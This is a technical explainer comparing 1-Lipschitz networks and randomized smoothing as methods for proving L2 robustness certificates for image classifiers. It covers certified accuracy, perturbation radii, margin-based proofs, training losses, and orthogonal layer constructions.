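# 1-Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing compared as sources of L2 robustness certificates

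## What do the two methods promise, and how are they scored?

An image classifier, now nearly always a neural network, assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Research on certified robustness tries to prove mathematically that no sufficiently small change to a given picture can alter its label. Two families of methods lead the field when the size of a change is measured by L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance also called Euclidean. A 1-Lipschitz network is built so that its output never changes by a greater distance than its input does. Randomized smoothing works with almost any network and takes a vote over the labels the network gives to many noisy copies of the picture.

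### Adversarial examples

Both methods address a weakness that two groups found independently. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade classifiers by adding a computed disturbance to the input, and in 2014, Szegedy and colleagues observed the same weakness in deep image classifiers (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). Szegedy's group called the altered inputs adversarial examples. A person sees no difference between the original picture and the altered one, yet the classifier gives them different labels. Random disturbances this small rarely change the label, but an attacker with access to the network needs little computation to find one that does.

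The first defences were empirical. The best known, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples while the network is learning and trains it to label them correctly. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain that such defences are hard to judge because a failed attack shows only that this particular attack failed. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. A certified defence supplies a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks not yet invented.

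### What a certificate covers

A classifier assigns the label f(x) to a picture x, represented as a list of colour values. The classifier is robust at x for radius ε if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε. Here ‖x′ − x‖₂ is the L2 length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the colour values.

That condition also sets the threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker can do. The attacker may know every weight in the network and have unlimited computing power. Only the length of the change is restricted. The condition covers unintentional changes too, such as a faulty camera sensor producing the same x′.

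A certificate is a proven radius around one picture within which the predicted label cannot change. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier mistakes a dog for a cat, the certificate guarantees only that it will make the same mistake on every picture within that radius. Even a useless program that answers "cat" for every input has an unlimited radius around every picture.

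The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest picture with a different label. The true distance may be much larger, so a small certificate does not prove that a picture is vulnerable. For this reason, Brau and colleagues treat robustness and certifiability as logically independent. Heavy data augmentation may produce a network that is hard to fool but offers no way to prove it. For a simple linear classifier, a short formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

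A 1-Lipschitz network computes a score for each label, and its construction or training keeps its Lipschitz constant at or below 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines a function F as K-Lipschitz if ‖F(u) − F(v)‖₂ ≤ K‖u − v‖₂ for all inputs u and v. With K = 1, the L2 change in the scores is never larger than the L2 change in the input, so the gap between the highest score and the runner-up (the margin) determines a radius within which the label cannot change. One pass through the network gives both the label and the radius. The certificate is deterministic because it follows from the weights and the output.

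Randomized smoothing starts from an ordinary network, the base classifier. The procedure adds random Gaussian noise to each of many copies of the image, runs the base classifier on them and returns the most frequent label. A larger majority gives a larger certified radius. The certificate applies to this whole voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the base classifier alone. The majority has to be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate is probabilistic. Researchers choose a failure probability α in advance, usually 0.001, as an upper bound on the chance that one run returns a false certificate.

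### From certificates to a score

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share that it labels correctly and certifies at that radius. Papers on Lipschitz networks often call this verified robust accuracy (VRA) or certified robust accuracy (CRA). A certificate does not show that a label is correct, so certified accuracy counts a wrong label as a failure however large its certified radius. At radius zero, certified accuracy equals clean accuracy, and for any one classifier it never rises as the radius grows.

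*LiST* (2026) states that a classifier's true robust accuracy is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under attack. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 pictures correctly. At radius ε, it certifies 60 of those 80, and the best available attack changes the label on 12 of the other 20. Its true robust accuracy is then between 60% and 68%, because the remaining 8 pictures may be safe or may fall to a better attack.

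A smoothed classifier's score is itself an estimate. Cohen and colleagues report approximate certified accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the sampling procedure returns the correct label with a large enough radius. The procedure may abstain when the vote is too close, and an abstention counts as a failure. They found that the approximate figure differs negligibly from a rigorous lower bound when α is small.

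The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each colour value, and different noise levels suit different radii. Cohen and colleagues therefore list the result at the best noise level for each radius on ImageNet. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, likewise take the best of three noise levels for each method they compare. A single row in such a table can combine several classifiers, and perhaps none of them achieves every figure in the row. Lipschitz papers more often score one network at several radii, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained separate ImageNet networks for a small radius and a large one.

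### The datasets

Four datasets of labelled photographs recur in this research. CIFAR-10 has 32×32-pixel images and 10 labels, such as aeroplane, cat and truck. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size and 100 labels. Tiny-ImageNet has 64×64-pixel images and 200 labels. ImageNet, the largest, has 1,000 labels, and researchers usually feed its images to the network at 224×224 pixels. Lipschitz papers tend to report results on all four datasets, while smoothing papers concentrate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

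The number of labels and the size of the images both affect how a score should be read. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so a certified accuracy of 20% is weak on CIFAR-10 but substantial on ImageNet. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers and an ImageNet image of 150,528.

### The radii and what they mean in pixels

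Lipschitz papers usually use radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (0.141, 0.282 and 0.424). Smoothing papers use round decimals and extend to much larger radii. Carlini and colleagues report radii from 0.25 to 1 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.5 to 3 on ImageNet. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) extends the CIFAR-10 range to 2.5, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports radii up to 2.25 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet.

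The two sets of radii have no value in common, and 0.25 is the only usual smoothing radius within the Lipschitz range. The scores can still be partly compared because certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius. A Lipschitz network's unreported score at 0.25 is therefore at least its score at 72/255 and at most its score at 36/255.

All these radii are measured on colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The scale has to be stated because doubling it doubles every radius. Carlini and colleagues use an image-denoising model that takes values from −1 to 1, so they halve the radius they compute before reporting it.

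Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one step (one grey level) is 1/255 of the full range. If an attacker spreads a change of length ε evenly over all d values of a picture, each value moves by ε/√d, or 255ε/√d grey levels. The table gives this per-value change for the common radii.

| L2 radius | CIFAR-10: grey levels per value | ImageNet: grey levels per value |
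|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (0.141) | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.16 |
| 72/255 (0.282) | 1.30 | 0.19 |
| 108/255 (0.424) | 1.95 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 4.60 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 9.20 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 13.80 | 1.97 |

A perturbation of radius 1 on ImageNet, spread evenly, moves each value by about 0.66 of a grey level, almost the same as radius 36/255 on CIFAR-10. An ImageNet picture is seven times as wide and seven times as high as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the same change per value has seven times the L2 norm, and 7 × 36/255 is 0.99. A radius that looks large beside the Lipschitz convention can therefore be modest for a larger picture. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a fixed radius is "less impressive" at higher resolution, but they argue that larger pictures also tolerate more noise, which lets smoothing certify larger radii on them.

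An attacker can concentrate the change instead of spreading it evenly. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a change of length 1 could move one pixel by 255 grey levels, ten by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. Strictly, these figures apply to single colour values, of which each pixel has three. At radius 36/255, the attacker could move one value by 36 grey levels, or 36 values by 6 each. A certificate covers all of these choices, and the concentrated ones make the threat more serious than the averages in the table suggest.

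Changes this small are enough to defeat an undefended network. Brau and colleagues plot a CIFAR-10 picture that reaches the decision boundary of an ordinary 56-layer network after a change of length about 0.07. Spread evenly, that change is about a third of a grey level per value. According to Carlini and colleagues, modern classifiers often have close to 0% accuracy against changes of length 0.5.

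Some changes that look trivial to a person lie outside the usual radii. Brightening every value of an ImageNet picture by one grey level is a change of length 1.52, which a certificate of radius 1 does not cover. For a CIFAR-10 picture the same change has length 0.22, which is beyond 36/255 but within 72/255. A classifier's prediction may well stay the same under a change outside the certified radius, but the certificate does not prove that it will.

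### How many pictures the score rests on

The two methods also differ in how much of the test set is practical to certify. Smoothing needs thousands of passes through the network to certify one picture. Cohen and colleagues certified all 10,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set but only 500 from ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues also used all of CIFAR-10, along with 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1% subset of the ImageNet validation set (500 of its 50,000 pictures) as typical for smoothing. Lipschitz networks need only one pass per picture, which makes it practical to certify all of ImageNet, as *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) notes.

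A score from a small subset carries sampling error. If a classifier's certified accuracy on the full set is p, the standard error of its score on n randomly drawn images is approximately √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5 and n = 500, this is about 2.2 percentage points, so an approximate 95% interval extends more than 4 points either side of the reported figure. The standard error falls to 1.6 points with 1,000 images, 0.5 with 10,000 and 0.2 with 50,000. It is also somewhat smaller when accuracy is far from 50%. At a certified accuracy of 15%, for example, it is 1.6 points with 500 images.

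This uncertainty is separate from the failure probability α. Lowering α makes each certificate more trustworthy, but it does not make the 500 pictures more representative of the other 49,500.

If two smoothing papers each use their own random sample of 500 ImageNet pictures and both report scores of about 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points, so a 3-point gap could easily come from the choice of pictures. If both papers use the same 500 pictures, part of the error cancels, because a hard picture tends to lower both scores. When a smoothing score from 500 pictures is compared with a Lipschitz network's score on the full validation set, the standard error is still a little over 2 points, nearly all of it from the smoothing score.

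## How does a 1-Lipschitz network certify in one pass?

In a 1-Lipschitz network, dividing the margin by √2 gives a certified radius. The proof is short and holds for every image, but training has to make the margin large.

### From margin to radius

Let F(x) be the vector of scores for a picture x, and let k be the predicted label, which has the highest score. Suppose an attacker replaces x with x′ at distance r. The scores then change by Δ = F(x′) − F(x), and ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ r because the network is 1-Lipschitz.

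The label changes only if some rival label j catches up with k. The gap F_k − F_j shrinks fastest when F_k falls and F_j rises by equal amounts while all the other scores stay still. Both movements must fit within a total length of r, so each is at most r/√2 and the gap loses at most √2·r. In symbols:

|Δ_k − Δ_j| ≤ √2 · √(Δ_k² + Δ_j²) ≤ √2 · r

Every rival trails k by at least the margin M(x). If √2·r is smaller than M(x), label k therefore still has the highest score at x′. The certified radius is

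R(x) = M(x) / √2

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove the general certified radius M(x)/(√2·L) for a network with Lipschitz constant L, where M(x) is the margin. With L = 1, margins of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60 are enough to certify radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, respectively.

Allowing each score to move by the full distance r would give a radius of only M(x)/2. The radius M(x)/√2 is 41% larger because two scores cannot both move that far at once. If there are only two labels, the network can output a single score f(x) whose sign gives the label, and the certified radius is then |f(x)|.

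### A tighter constant for each pair of labels

The factor √2 allows for the worst possible pair of labels, and many pairs are less sensitive than that. In most classifiers the last layer computes each score from a shared feature vector h(x), as F_i(x) = w_i·h(x) + b_i, with one weight vector w_i for each label. The gap between labels k and j depends on h(x) only through w_k − w_j. If the earlier layers together have Lipschitz constant K, the gap can change at most K_kj = K·‖w_k − w_j‖₂ times as fast as the input. This gives the radius

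R(x) = min over j ≠ k of (F_k(x) − F_j(x)) / K_kj

This radius is never smaller than the one from the √2 formula, provided L in that formula is the product of K and the last layer's constant. If K = 1 and the weight vectors are perpendicular with length 1, K_kj equals √2 and the two formulas agree. If two of the vectors are instead 60° apart, K_kj falls to 1 and the same gap gives a 41% larger radius.

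A class other than the runner-up can limit the certified radius. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 0.4 and "truck" by 0.6, and the Lipschitz constants for the two pairs are 0.8 and 1.5. An attacker would need a change of at least 0.5 to reach "dog" but perhaps only 0.4 to reach "truck", so the certified radius is 0.4.

Tsuzuku and colleagues already gave a per-pair condition of this kind. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, made it part of the classifier itself. Their GloRo networks have one extra output, written ⊥, which stands for "cannot certify":

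F_⊥(x) = max over j ≠ k of (F_j(x) + ε·K_kj)

The score of ⊥ is the highest score any other class could reach, relative to F_k, after a change of length ε. If F_k(x) is still larger, the prediction is certified at radius ε. Otherwise ⊥ has the top score and the network abstains. A GloRo network computes an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant from its weights, and training pushes that bound down instead of fixing the constant at exactly 1. Dividing all the scores by the bound would produce a 1-Lipschitz network with the same labels and radii.

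The per-pair formula also gives the last layer more freedom. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, note that if the weight vectors must stay at right angles, turning one to improve its label forces others to turn too. With 100 labels, this seriously hinders learning. They kept every vector at length 1, let the directions vary freely and certified with the per-pair formula. On a 15-layer network for CIFAR-100, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 4.71 percentage points and clean accuracy by 4.80.

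### Why a large margin alone proves nothing

Brau and colleagues plot an ordinary 56-layer network (a ResNet-56) that starts with a margin of 10.2 on one image but changes its label after a disturbance of about 0.07. Wrongly treating this network as 1-Lipschitz would give a radius of 7.2, about a hundred times the distance at which the label changes. For the same image, a 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only 0.34, about a thirtieth as large, but certifies a radius of about 0.24, more than three times the distance at which the ordinary network fails.

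Over that distance of 0.07, the ordinary network's margin falls by an average of about 146 per unit of distance, while a 1-Lipschitz network's margin can fall by at most 1.41 per unit. Dividing the first rate by the second shows that the ordinary network's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100.

A margin matters only relative to the network's Lipschitz constant, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies both by ten without changing any label. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) observe in *Pay attention to your loss* that if a conventional network has a finite Lipschitz constant L, dividing its scores by L makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its decision boundary. But computing L exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for large networks in general.

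### Why the layer constants multiply

An upper bound on L is much easier to obtain. Suppose the first layer f₁ has constant L₁ and the second layer f₂ has constant L₂. For any two inputs u and v,

‖f₂(f₁(u)) − f₂(f₁(v))‖₂ ≤ L₂ · ‖f₁(u) − f₁(v)‖₂ ≤ L₂ · L₁ · ‖u − v‖₂

The same step applies to each further layer, so the network's constant is at most the product of the layer constants. A linear layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. Adding a bias doesn't change this constant. ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, has constant 1. Most designers of 1-Lipschitz networks keep each layer's constant at or below 1 because this ensures that the whole network's constant is also at most 1.

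For an ordinary network, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far higher than the network's true constant. If one layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and another by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, each has constant 10 and the product is 100. But together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Without activation functions between the layers, the product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Ordinary training does nothing to align these directions. Small errors also compound with depth, so an overestimate of 10% per layer grows to a factor of about 117 over fifty layers.

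Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose the product bound was on a small convolutional network. The bound was 39.9 times the steepest slope they found, though the true ratio may be lower because their search may have missed the steepest point. The median certified radius was 0.012, while an attack on the same network needed a median change of 0.97, about 80 times as large.

A better estimate of the Lipschitz constant would have closed much of that gap, but it cannot move a decision boundary that lies close to the data. Even with perfect knowledge of the ResNet-56, nobody could certify a radius of more than about 0.07 for the picture in Brau and colleagues' example. The constraint therefore has to be applied during training, when it can both tighten the bound and move the boundary away from the pictures.

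When Tsuzuku and colleagues trained their small network with the Lipschitz bound included in the loss (the quantity that training minimises), the product bound fell to an estimated 1.42 times the steepest slope found. The median certified radius rose to 1.02, so half the pictures had a certified radius larger than the median successful attack on the ordinary network.

Leino and colleagues found the same effect in GloRo networks, though it weakened on harder datasets. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the steepest slope they could find was 83% of the upper bound, compared with about 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet. If the slope they found on CIFAR-10 were the true Lipschitz constant, certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 would rise from 58% to 64%.

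These calculations all use a global Lipschitz constant, which holds for every possible input. A local constant, the steepest slope within a small region around one input, is never larger and may be much smaller, but it has to be computed again for each input. The global constant is fixed once training ends, so certification takes a single pass.

Leino and colleagues prove that using a global constant need not mean fewer certificates. If local constants certify a finite set of pictures at radius ε, another classifier gives those pictures the same labels and certifies all of them with one global constant. The proof uses the fact that two such pictures with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, since otherwise their midpoint would lie within ε of both and need both labels. The new classifier can therefore place its boundary halfway between them and have its score rise steadily with distance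 from the boundary. The theorem guarantees only that such a classifier exists, and training may not find it. In their trained networks, the average local slope they found was between 6% and 35% of the global bound.

### When the certificate equals the true distance

With two labels, the network has a single score f, which is zero on the decision boundary. The distance from x to the nearest boundary point is d(x), and f changes by |f(x)| along the straight line to that point. A 1-Lipschitz function changes by at most the distance travelled, so |f(x)| ≤ d(x). The certified radius |f(x)| is exact when it equals d(x).

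The certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary only if the score f changes at the full rate of 1 along the whole line from the input to the nearest boundary point. If the rate were 0.5 throughout, the certificate would cover only half the true distance. For the two to be equal, the gradient of f, the vector that gives its direction and rate of steepest increase, must have length 1 along that line. A signed distance function is a score that equals the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other.

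Béthune and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, any division of the inputs between two labels has a matching 1-Lipschitz score whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. They also show that the best certificates at maximum accuracy come from the signed distance to the ideal classifier's boundary. Nobody can write that function down, because the ideal classifier is unknown. If the score f is a signed distance function, the shortest attack is also trivial to compute, because the step −f(x)·∇f(x) from x lands on the boundary. This does not weaken the guarantee, because the step is exactly as long as the certified radius.

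With more than two labels, the certificate is tight only if the gap to the nearest rival closes at its maximum rate, which is √2 or K_kj depending on the formula. Trained networks fall short of this. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares certificates with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, on a CIFAR-10 version of its network BRONet. At a radius of 36/255, certified accuracy was 69.9% and accuracy under attack was 76.1%. At 108/255 the figures were 40.4% and 62.6%, so the difference grew from 6 points to 22. Stronger attacks might reduce this difference.

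### Training decides who gets the margin

If two pictures at distance D have different labels, their certified radii cannot add up to more than D, because a picture within both radii would need both labels. A network's limited size restricts the radii further. Lai and colleagues found no training picture with a margin above 2.0, even when they strengthened the part of the loss that rewards large margins. The choice of loss determines which pictures and which pairs of labels get the available margin.

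In the formulas below, y is the correct label and M = F_y − max over j ≠ y of F_j, so M is negative when the network is wrong. The target radius is ε, and the network is 1-Lipschitz unless stated otherwise. The usual starting point is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where softmax turns the scores into probabilities p_i = exp(F_i) / Σ_j exp(F_j). An ordinary network can reduce this loss on pictures it classifies correctly just by scaling up its scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot, so the scale that the loss applies to the scores affects what the network learns.

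**Hinge loss.** This loss penalises any shortfall from a required margin m:

max(0, m − M), with m = √2·ε

The loss is zero once the network classifies the picture correctly and certifies it at ε, so only pictures that fall short of this target contribute to the gradient. For those pictures, the loss falls at the same rate as the margin grows, whether the network gets the picture badly wrong or narrowly misses certifying it.

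**Cross-entropy with offset and temperature.** Tsuzuku and colleagues added √2·ε·L to every score except the correct one before computing cross-entropy. Subtracting an offset m from the correct score has the same effect. A later version, which Brau and colleagues also describe, adds a temperature t:

−t · log p_y, with p = softmax((F − m·e_y)/t)

Here e_y is a vector with 1 in the position of the correct label and 0 elsewhere. The offset sets the margin at which the push towards a larger margin begins to fade, and the temperature t sets how gradually it fades. As t approaches zero, the formula approaches the hinge loss. Suppose there is one rival label, the offset is 0.6 and a picture already has a margin of 1.0. The push is then 2% of its maximum at t = 0.1, but still 40% at t = 1. Training at a high temperature therefore keeps widening margins that are already large, which usually lowers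 clean accuracy somewhat.

Béthune and colleagues, who use the inverse temperature τ = 1/t, analyse the two-label case as t grows without limit. In this limit, training maximises the average certified radius, counting the radius as negative for any picture the network misclassifies. The resulting classifier can be almost as inaccurate as a coin toss even when the two classes do not overlap, because large radii on some pictures can outweigh many errors on others.

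**Certificate regularization.** Singla and colleagues noted that cross-entropy stops widening the margin once the loss is small, even if the network could still learn a larger one. They subtracted the certified radius from the loss, with a weight γ:

−log p_y − γ · max(0, M/√2)

The extra term rewards any increase in a correctly labelled image's margin, however large that margin already is. Lai and colleagues criticise the term for switching on abruptly when an image becomes correctly labelled and for letting the easiest images dominate training.

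**The GloRo loss.** Leino and colleagues applied ordinary cross-entropy to all the outputs, including ⊥, which is never the correct answer:

−log [ exp(F_y) / (exp(F_⊥) + Σ_i exp(F_i)) ]

Training can lower F_⊥ by widening the gap to the most threatening rival or by reducing the constant K_kj, so the loss controls both the margin and the Lipschitz bound. The extra margin goes mainly to one pair of labels at a time, so pushing one rival away could let another take its place. Hu and colleagues showed in their 2023 work on ImageNet that this is inefficient with many labels. During the first 100 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, the most threatening rival changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of the images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10.

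**EMMA.** Hu and colleagues' replacement, Efficient Margin Maximization, raises all the rivals at once:

−log [ exp(F_y) / Σ_i exp(F_i + ε_i·K_yi) ], with ε_i = (F_y − F_i)/K_yi, limited to the range from 0 to ε

The added term is zero for the correct label. For each rival i, ε_i is the radius already certified against that rival, capped at the target ε. If a rival trails the correct label by less than the target requires, the added term makes their scores equal in the loss. A rival that trails by more gets the full ε·K_yi but stays behind, and one that is already ahead gets nothing. Training treats ε_i as fixed at each step, and the required radius grows as the network improves. The loss spreads the margin over every competitive rival instead of mainly the nearest one.

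**Logit annealing.** Lai and colleagues designed this loss for BRONet on the assumption that a 1-Lipschitz network cannot give every picture a large margin:

−T · (1 − p_y)^β · log p_y, with p = softmax((F − ξ·e_y)/T)

T is again a temperature and ξ an offset, and the standard settings are T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. The new factor, (1 − p_y)^β, shrinks the loss for pictures that already have a comfortable margin. With a single rival class, it is about 0.65 at a margin of 0.2, 0.49 at a margin of 0.6 and 0.13 at a margin of 1.5. This shifts training effort from the easiest pictures to those with small and moderate margins.

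Lai and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-100. The median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularization added, and 0.284 with logit annealing. Certificate regularization produced the widest spread of radii, with a variance of 0.100 compared with 0.080 for logit annealing. This is expected, because its loss keeps rewarding images whose margins are already large. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, they changed only the loss of a small 1-Lipschitz network, from cross-entropy to logit annealing, and certified accuracy at radius 108/255 rose from 29.2% to 32.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.9%.

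## How are layers kept 1-Lipschitz, and which construction works best?

A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz if the spectral norm of its weight matrix is at most 1. Ordinary training does not enforce this limit. Methods that enforce it differ in how much computation they need and how much they shrink the signal passing through the network.

### Why dividing by the spectral norm is not enough

The simplest way to keep a layer 1-Lipschitz is to divide its weight matrix by an estimate of the matrix's spectral norm. The estimate usually comes from the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector settles on the direction that the matrix stretches most. After the division, vectors in that direction keep their length, but vectors in other directions may shrink. If every layer shrinks a vector to 90% of its length, only about 4% is left after thirty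 layers. Differences between images along such a direction then contribute almost nothing to the margin. Gradients shrink in the same way as they pass back through the layers during training.

An orthogonal matrix W avoids this loss because it only rotates or reflects vectors, which preserves their length. It satisfies WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W and I is the identity matrix. Its singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, all equal 1.

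One early method added a penalty to the loss that grows with the distance between WᵀW and I. Brau and colleagues explain that this pulls the weights towards orthogonality without guaranteeing that they reach it. They also show that, with the right step size, one gradient step on the penalty is identical to one step of a standard algorithm, the Björck–Bowie iteration:

W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW))

Each step replaces a singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. Repeating the step until all the values are close enough to 1 constructs an orthogonal matrix, whereas a penalty only loosely enforces orthogonality.

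### Computing an orthogonal matrix from a free one

Most constructions train an unrestricted matrix V and compute the layer's weights W from it with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust V, but every training step has to evaluate the formula and differentiate through it. After training, most of these layers can store W and skip the formula.

The matrix exponential starts from A = V − Vᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that its transpose is −A:

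W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so W is orthogonal. In two dimensions, if A has rows (0, −*a*) and (*a*, 0), exp(A) is a rotation by *a* radians.

The Cayley transform also uses a skew-symmetric A but replaces the infinite series with one matrix inversion:

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) instead takes

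W = V(VᵀV)^(−1/2)

This sets every singular value of V to 1 and otherwise changes V as little as possible. Computing the inverse square root normally takes ten rounds of Newton's method. But when Lai and colleagues started from a common random initialisation instead of the identity matrix, the result was still not orthogonal after 50 rounds.

In their *Recipe* paper, Hu and colleagues proposed a cheaper formula. It uses the Cholesky decomposition, which factors VVᵀ into LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above its diagonal. The weights are then

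W = L⁻¹V

The rows of W are orthonormal because WWᵀ = L⁻¹(LLᵀ)(Lᵀ)⁻¹ = I. The Gram–Schmidt process, which makes the rows perpendicular one after another, gives the same result. Hu and colleagues report that this construction is typically twice as fast as the Cayley transform.

The block reflector (BRO) of Lai and colleagues uses a V with m rows and a smaller number n of columns:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

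The matrix V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by V's columns. Subtracting twice that projection from the vector reverses the part in this space and leaves the rest unchanged, so W is a reflection. The formula needs no iterative approximation, and the only matrix it inverts is n×n. A single BRO layer cannot represent a general rotation, but two reflections in succession can produce one, so a stack of layers is less limited. V must not be square, because W would then equal −I regardless of V's entries.

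The choice of n affected training time far more than accuracy. When Lai and colleagues increased n from m/8 to 3m/4 on CIFAR-100, the time per epoch rose from 1.57 to 3.75 minutes, while certified accuracy at radius 36/255 stayed between 39.7% and 40.2%.

### Why convolutions are harder

Image classifiers rely heavily on convolutions, which slide a small k×k grid of weights, the kernel, across the picture and compute a weighted sum at each position. Each position holds c values, called channels. A convolution on an s×s picture can be written as a single matrix with cs² rows and columns. With 64 channels and a 32×32 picture, the matrix has 65,536 rows and columns and more than four billion entries, which makes it far too large to orthogonalise directly.

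A convolution with an orthogonal kernel can still stretch its input, because neighbouring positions overlap. For example, a one-dimensional kernel with two weights of 0.707 has length 1 as a vector, but it multiplies a constant input by √2.

Block convolution orthogonal parameterization (BCOP) makes a k×k convolution orthogonal by orthogonalising 2k − 1 matrices (five for a 3×3 kernel) with the Björck–Bowie iteration and combining them into a single kernel. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, by Prach, Brau and colleagues, describes BCOP and six other layers in a common notation. Since BCOP produces an ordinary kernel, the trained layer runs as fast as any other convolution.

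*Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) extends BCOP to strides, groups and other features of modern networks, and narrows the gap in training time too. On ImageNet, its layer takes at most 1.13 times as long as an unconstrained convolution.

Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) applies the exponential series to convolutions, with each higher power of A adding one more convolution. SOC uses only the first terms of the series, usually five in training and twelve at test time, according to Prach and colleagues. Dropping the rest makes the layer slightly non-orthogonal. For the two-dimensional rotation with a = 1, ending the series at A⁴ shrinks vectors by 0.6%, and ending it at A⁵ stretches them by 0.1%. With twelve terms, the error in this example is at most a few billionths.

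The original SOC layer also repeats its convolutions for every image, so it stays slow after training. Boissin and colleagues avoid this by computing the exponential's kernel explicitly once per weight update.

Cayley, LOT and BRO all require an inverse or an inverse square root. Inverting a convolution generally produces a kernel as large as the image, so these layers work in the frequency domain, where the Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. If the image wraps around, so that its right edge borders its left, a convolution multiplies each frequency component by its own c×c complex matrix. The Fourier transform preserves length when suitably scaled, so the convolution is orthogonal exactly when each of these matrices preserves length.

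The kernel with two weights of 0.707 fails this condition. It multiplies a constant signal, the lowest frequency, by 1.414 and a signal that alternates between 1 and −1, the highest frequency, by 0. An orthogonal convolution with one channel multiplies every frequency by a factor of magnitude 1.

Inversion is possible in the frequency domain but requires a lot of computation, because a 32×32 picture has 1,024 frequencies. In Prach and colleagues' operation counts, the leading term for preparing the weights with c channels, a k×k kernel and an s×s picture is c³k⁴ for AOL (a layer described below), s²c³ for Cayley and 4s²c³t for LOT with t Newton rounds. With a 3×3 kernel, a 32×32 picture and ten rounds, these are 81c³, 1,024c³ and 40,960c³. Hu and colleagues note in the LipNeXt paper that the complex numbers also prevent BRONet from taking full advantage of fast low-precision hardware.

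Wrapping the image around also mixes features from opposite edges. Lai and colleagues reduce this by adding a border of zeros before the Fourier transform and, on most datasets, removing it afterwards. Removing the border can slightly reduce the L2 norm but cannot increase it, so the certificate remains valid.

### Almost-orthogonal layers

The almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layer (AOL) gives up exact orthogonality in exchange for a much simpler formula. It multiplies each column of a free matrix P by its own factor:

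W = PD, with D_ii = (Σ_j |PᵀP|_ij)^(−1/2)

D is diagonal. The entry (PᵀP)_ij measures the overlap between columns i and j of P, so a column that overlaps heavily with others shrinks more.

A small example can be checked by hand. Let P have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Its spectral norm is 1.618, so it breaks the limit. The steps are:

- PᵀP has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), so its row sums are 2 and 3.
- The scaling factors are 1/√2 and 1/√3.
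- W = PD has rows (0.707, 0.577) and (0, 0.577).
- WᵀW has rows (1/2, 1/√6) and (1/√6, 2/3), with trace 7/6 and determinant 1/6.
- The eigenvalues of WᵀW solve λ² − (7/6)λ + 1/6 = 0, which gives 1 and 1/6.

The singular values of W, which are the square roots of these eigenvalues, are 1 and 0.408. The layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz, but it shrinks vectors along one direction to 41% of their length.

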